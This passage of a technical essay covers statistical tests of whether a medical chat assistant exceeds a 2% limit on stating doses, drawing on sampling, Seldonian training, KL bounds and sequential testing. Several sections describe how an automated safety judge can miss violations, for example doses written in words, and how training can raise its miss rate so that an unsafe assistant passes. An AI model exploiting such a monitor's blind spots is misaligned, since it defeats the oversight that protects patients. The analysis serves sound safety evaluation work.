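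In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on exam questions from 200 labelled answers, which they had grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error depended on how they divided the labels among the groups. It was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 when larger groups got more. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations reduced it only slightly further, to 2.4.

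The confidence scores in that experiment were badly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimate because the scores only sorted the answers. The company can use a reference judge in the same way. Suppose the reference judge marks 500 of the 9,820 passed replies as suspicious, and 400 of those contain a dose, as do 86 of the other 9,320. If the pharmacists label 55 suspicious replies and 245 of the others, and weight each group by its size, the margin of error is about ±1.2 points, compared with ±2.4 from 300 unsorted passed replies. If the reference judge is wrong about many replies, the interval is wider but the estimate is still unbiased.

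Estimating the violation rate by measuring the judge's error rates usually takes more labels than labelling a random sample directly. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods for 56 combinations of a judge and a model on each of two exams. Measuring the judge required fewer labels for only 6 combinations on one exam and for none on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many labels as direct sampling. By the same formula, the company would need about 1.7 times as many labels even if the judge's miss rate were still 20%. These comparisons leave out the extra work of finding enough violations to label.

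The pharmacists' errors carry into the estimate. If they mislabel 1% of permitted replies as violations, the estimated rate rises by almost one percentage point, so this estimate also needs the second check on reported violations.

After release, the company should keep labelling a random sample of replies and record the judge's version and cut-off with each label, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for software agents. Reviewing only the replies on which two automated judges disagree would take less work, but it would miss errors that both judges make on the same reply.

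## Testing whether a trained model meets the limit

Besides estimating how often the assistant breaks the rule, the company has to decide whether to release it. A test bases that decision on the labels. If the assistant breaks the rule in 2% of replies or more, the test limits the chance of releasing it, usually to at most 5%.

### Testing with human labels alone

In the simplest test, pharmacists label a random sample of replies, and the company releases the assistant if they find no violations. The sample sizes are the same as for the judge's miss rate, so 299 replies without a violation show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%). Showing a rate below 2% takes 149 clean replies. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The 95% confidence means that an assistant at or above the stated rate would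 pass at most 5% of the time, not that this assistant has a 95% chance of being below it.

Requiring a sample with no violations also rejects many assistants that meet the limit. An assistant with a true violation rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass the 149-reply test only 22% of the time. A test with a larger sample can allow some violations. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the exact rule for planning: k violations are acceptable if an assistant exactly at the limit would produce k or fewer at most 5% of the time.

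| Labelled replies | Most violations allowed under a 2% limit | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

The company has to fix the sample size before it starts. If it labels 149 replies, finds one violation and then decides to label more, it is running a different test. (Allowing for one violation from the start would have taken 236 replies.)

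These numbers assume independent replies, which in practice means one reply per prompt. Suppose the assistant always states a dose on 2% of prompts and never on the others. If the company samples eight replies to each of 38 prompts, it has 304 replies, but there is a 46% chance that none of them states a dose. With 304 separate prompts, the chance would be 0.2%. Kaur found that the share of harmful replies can't be calculated from the published safety results for Anthropic's Claude 2, because the developers sampled five replies per prompt and reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful reply.

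The judge can't take the pharmacists' place in this test. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag at least one of 299 harmless replies 95% of the time, so even a perfect assistant would usually fail. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about automated grading. Without a human check on the flagged cases, the grader's false alarms limit how low a violation rate a test can rule out.

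### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues build a test into the training procedure itself. Their method follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Ordinary constrained training looks for a model that meets a limit. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy a condition on the whole procedure:

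P(g(trained model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g is a measure of bad behaviour that the user chooses, where values above 0 are unacceptable, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the company, g could be the true violation rate minus 2%. Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes, where g measured whether a new treatment plan made dangerously low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a plan that increased dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

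Chittepu and colleagues apply the framework to language models in three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the model under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold.
3. Score replies to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is below the threshold, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

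The pessimistic constraint in the second step gives the model room to spare. Training checks the cost many times on the same prompts, so the measured average tends to look better than it is. The extra margin makes the model more likely to pass, but the guarantee comes only from the third step. The upper bound there is

average cost + t · s/√N

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, N is the number of held-out replies and t depends on δ. Suppose the company holds back 4,000 prompts and sets δ to 10%, for which t is about 1.28. If the judge flags 1.8% of the replies, the bound is 2.07% and the assistant fails. If it flags 1.7%, the bound is 1.96% and the assistant passes.

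"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, because the algorithm returns no model. But Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might then go back to the base model, which nobody has tested against the limit.

The experiment consisted of 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training sets of 1,000 examples and a δ of 10%. None of the trained models exceeded the threshold on a large held-out dataset. If the trials are independent, 30 successes are just enough to show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence (0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%). Independence is doubtful, though, because the training sets were resampled from the same data. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would stop an unsafe one.

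In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run.

The guarantee doesn't account for the cost model's own errors, because the proof uses only the cost model's scores and not people's judgement of the replies. It defines g as the average score that the cost model gives to the policy's replies, minus the threshold. The next step is that each held-out score is an unbiased estimate of g, which is true by definition, since the same cost model produces both. (As written, this is true only for a threshold of 0. Any other threshold has to be subtracted from each score first.) If the cost model gives every dose written in words a cost of zero, the proof still holds however many such doses the assistant writes. The experiments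 couldn't reveal such a failure either, because they used the same definition of a safe model.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between replies, without the safe-or-harmful labels that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point. If a model meets a threshold of 0, that therefore doesn't mean it meets any particular limit on harmful replies.

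The company could fix this by using the pharmacists' labels in the third step. It should then also replace the formula for the bound, because if 299 labelled replies contain no violation, their standard deviation is 0 and the formula gives an absurd upper bound of 0%. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues mention as an alternative, is valid for any sample size but gives a bound of 7.1% at 95% confidence, while the exact calculation gives 1.0%.

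Other guarantees depend on the cost in the same way. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs during learning stays within its limits. They assume that the observed costs are correct on average for each action, which is false if the judge supplying those costs has a blind spot.

### A test that allows for the judge's errors

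Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to keep the judge and still make a claim about true violations. The test in *Noisy but Valid* starts from the flag rate that a model exactly at the limit b would have, which is the familiar F = f + (1 − m − f)b. It then subtracts a margin for three kinds of sampling error, in the flag rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate:

pass if flag rate < F − 1.645 · √[F(1 − F)/n + b² · m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − b)² · f(1 − f)/n₀]

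Suppose the judge scores 10,000 replies (n), and the company estimates its error rates from 200 labelled violations (n₁) and 1,000 labelled permitted replies (n₀). With m = 20% and f = 1%, F is 2.58% and the margin is 0.58 percentage points, so the assistant passes if the judge flags fewer than about 2.0% of its replies.

About three quarters of the variance behind that margin comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. Increasing the number of labelled permitted replies from 1,000 to 5,800 would raise the cut-off to 2.2%, while doubling the number of labelled violations would barely change it.

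For a limit this low, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about 73% of the time. If the pharmacists ignored the judge and labelled 1,200 random replies from the assistant, which takes the same number of labels, it would pass about 84% of the time. The company also wouldn't have to find 200 violations. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive a condition for when their test beats direct labelling. For the company's judge, at a true rate of 1%, the square of Youden's index would have to exceed about 1.6, but it is only 0.62.

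In the researchers' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the replies of Alpaca-7B, the test kept wrong passes near the intended 5%. Prediction-powered tests usually recognised good models more often. The theorem allows a wrong-pass rate of 5% plus an error that shrinks only as the number of labels grows, although the paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples. The researchers warn that the approximation may be poor for rare failures. A developer who uses the same labels to choose a judge and run the test needs a further correction.

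Labels from the wrong model cause a more serious problem. Suppose the company measured m and f on the untrained assistant, and training has since raised the miss rate to 85%. As calculated earlier, a true violation rate of 5.7% then produces a flag rate of 1.8%, which is below the cut-off of 2.0%. Over repeated tests, this assistant would pass about 73% of the time, as often as one with a true rate of 1%, because the judge flags both at the same rate.

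Fresh labels on the trained assistant's outputs would correct this, but would also show that the judge is no longer useful. At a miss rate of 85%, the cut-off falls to about 0.7%, which is below the judge's false-alarm rate. Even an assistant with no violations would therefore usually fail.

### Bounds from the starting model

Since the starting model doesn't change, the company might hope to test it once and derive a bound for every model trained from it. Suppose the starting model writes a dose in words in 0.1% of replies, and the judge never flags those replies.

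The bound is tight if the company doesn't train the model at all but samples 16 replies to each prompt and sends the one with the best score. This method is called best-of-n. The chosen reply can contain a dose in words only if at least one of the 16 does, so the violation rate is at most

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the chosen reply. A reply y is chosen with probability Aⁿ − Bⁿ, where A is the chance that a random reply scores no higher than y, and B is the chance that it scores lower than y. If the score ranks the violation above everything else, then A = 1 and B = 0.999, and the probability of choosing the violation is again 1.6%, the highest that any scoring rule can produce.

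A bound from the KL distance is much weaker. Sort all replies into two groups, those with the undetected violation and the rest, and let p and q be the violation's probability before and after training. Merging replies into groups can't increase the KL distance between two distributions, so

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL distance

With p = 0.001 and a distance of 2 nats, the largest q that satisfies this is about 0.39. At q = 0.386, the two terms are 0.386 × ln(386) ≈ 2.30 and 0.614 × ln(0.614/0.999) ≈ −0.30, which add up to about 2. The trained assistant could therefore write doses in words in up to 39% of its replies.

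The gap exists even when both policies have the same KL distance from the original model. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n moves the policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for 16 samples. A trained policy at that distance could break the rule in 36% of replies. Best-of-16 can make a reply at most 16 times as probable as before, while the KL distance limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. A trained policy can therefore make a rare violation hundreds of times as common at a moderate distance. To guarantee a violation rate below 2%, the company would have to keep the KL distance under about 0.04 nats.

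The 39% is a worst case, and training reaches it only if the reward favours the violation. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the best policy for a KL-penalised reward keeps the original ratio between two replies with equal reward. In the earlier example, however, a reply with the dose written in words earned 0.8 more than a permitted reply. The share of such replies would rise from 0.1% to 1.4% with a weight of 0.3 on the KL distance, and to 75% with a weight of 0.1.

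Even the best-of-16 bound requires knowing that the starting rate is at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean labels, whereas testing the final system directly takes only 149. The larger effort is worthwhile only if the company expects to change its judge or reward often, because the bound still holds after every such change.

### Calibrating a cap on the policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the cap on this ratio to keep a system within the limit. The developer starts with a safe policy that already meets the limit and a second policy optimised for reward. The released system uses the second policy's probabilities, but caps each reply's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To choose β, the developer takes labelled replies from earlier policies, initially the safe one, and reweights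 them to estimate the violation rate at each value of β. The developer starts with a small β and raises it until the estimate, plus an allowance for an unseen reply, reaches the limit. The system enforces the cap when it generates replies, by discarding some and sampling again, so neither model needs retraining.

The method needs true labels, such as the pharmacists', and a safe policy to start from. If the company's starting assistant states a dose in 10% of replies, it isn't safe enough, but an assistant that refuses all dosing questions might be.

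The guarantee also limits the violation rate only on average over possible sets of calibration labels, apart from a term that depends on how much β changes when one label changes. Suppose the limit is 2%, and nine calibrations in ten lead to a violation rate of 1% while the tenth leads to 11%. The average would be 2%, so the guarantee would hold. A Seldonian test with a δ of 5% wouldn't permit this, because 10% of releases would break the limit.

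Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on training data selection and on a small language model that proposes sequences in a simulated molecular design task. Without control, over 80% of the proposed sequences were invalid. Their experiment on medical answers instead used a related method to filter false claims out of finished text. Nobody seems to have tried the cap on a chat assistant with a rule like the company's.

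### Testing several saved versions

When a test with a 5% chance of error is repeated, the chance of at least one error grows. Suppose the company has ten saved versions of the assistant, all with a true violation rate of exactly 2%, and tests each on 149 fresh replies. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

The company can divide the 5% among the versions, allowing 0.5% for each, which raises the requirement from 149 clean replies to 263 per version. It needs fewer replies if it uses one set of prompts to choose the most promising version and a second set to test only that one.

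If that version fails, the company will probably train further and test again. It then needs fresh replies and a plan for dividing the 5% among an unknown number of attempts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which tests a series of model updates, makes each attempt's share inversely proportional to the square of its number, so the first test gets about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The total never exceeds 5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) allows repeated checks against a single held-out set, but its bounds are never tighter than an ordinary bound from the same data.

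### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Checking the result repeatedly as labels arrive causes the same inflation. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulates a tester who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples and stops once the bound falls below a 2% tolerance. When the true rate was exactly 2%, the tester wrongly certified 33% of the models. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly certified 3.3%.

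Such tests often take the form of a bet, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the model breaks the limit. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The company could multiply its stake by 0.995/0.98 ≈ 1.015 for each permitted reply and by 0.005/0.02 = 0.25 for each violation. At a true violation rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher rates, it loses money on average. After 198 permitted replies with no violations, the stake passes 20 and the company can stop. Each violation means it needs about 91 more permitted replies. The fixed test needed only 149 replies without a violation, so being able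 to stop at any time requires about 50 more labels in the best case.

A judge can help choose which replies the pharmacists label, but the best allocation for an estimate can be a poor one for a bet. Zhou, Xie and Liu show this for Neyman allocation, which labels few of the replies that the judge is confident about. Because each of these replies has a small chance of selection, it gets a large weight if it is labelled, and the tester has to keep every bet small in case one turns out badly. In their experiments on changes in accuracy, Neyman allocation needed more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. Their own method is more likely to label a reply when its true result could fall further below the judge's prediction. For the company, this would mean checking more of the replies that the judge confidently passes.

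These tests apply to one fixed model. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses the same mathematics, requires the developer to freeze the model before drawing the test data. If training continues, the company has to start the test again with a stake of 1, because the earlier evidence is about a different version of the model.

### Changed prompts after release

A test measures the violation rate only for the mix of prompts it used. If 5% of the test prompts ask about a dose for a particular person and the assistant states a dose in 20% of its replies to them, the violation rate is 1%. If such questions make up 15% of prompts after release, the rate is 3%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Chittepu et al. and Prinster et al. both assume that the mix of prompts stays the same.

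Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The comparison doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attempts at misuse, and Kaur found no large public collection of such attempts. But a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on harm in another unless we know something about how the two sets are related.

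The company can guard against a change in the mix of prompts by testing each kind separately. If it finds no violations in 36 replies to dosing questions and 736 replies to other prompts, it can claim violation rates below 10% and 0.5% respectively, with 95% confidence that both claims are true. The overall rate then stays below 2% until dosing questions exceed about 16% of all prompts. Separate testing doesn't cover new kinds of question or new ways of phrasing old ones, since they change the rates within each group.

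After release, the company can therefore reverse the bet and look for evidence that the assistant breaks the limit. Pharmacists label a random sample of live replies. Each violation multiplies the stake by 3, and each permitted reply multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96. A stake of 20 triggers an alarm. While the violation rate stays at or below 2%, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the true rate is 5.7% from the day of release, the alarm takes about 130 labels on average. A long period with few violations shrinks the stake to almost nothing, so a later rise would take far longer to detect. To limit this delay, the company should restart the bet at regular intervals and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the restarts.
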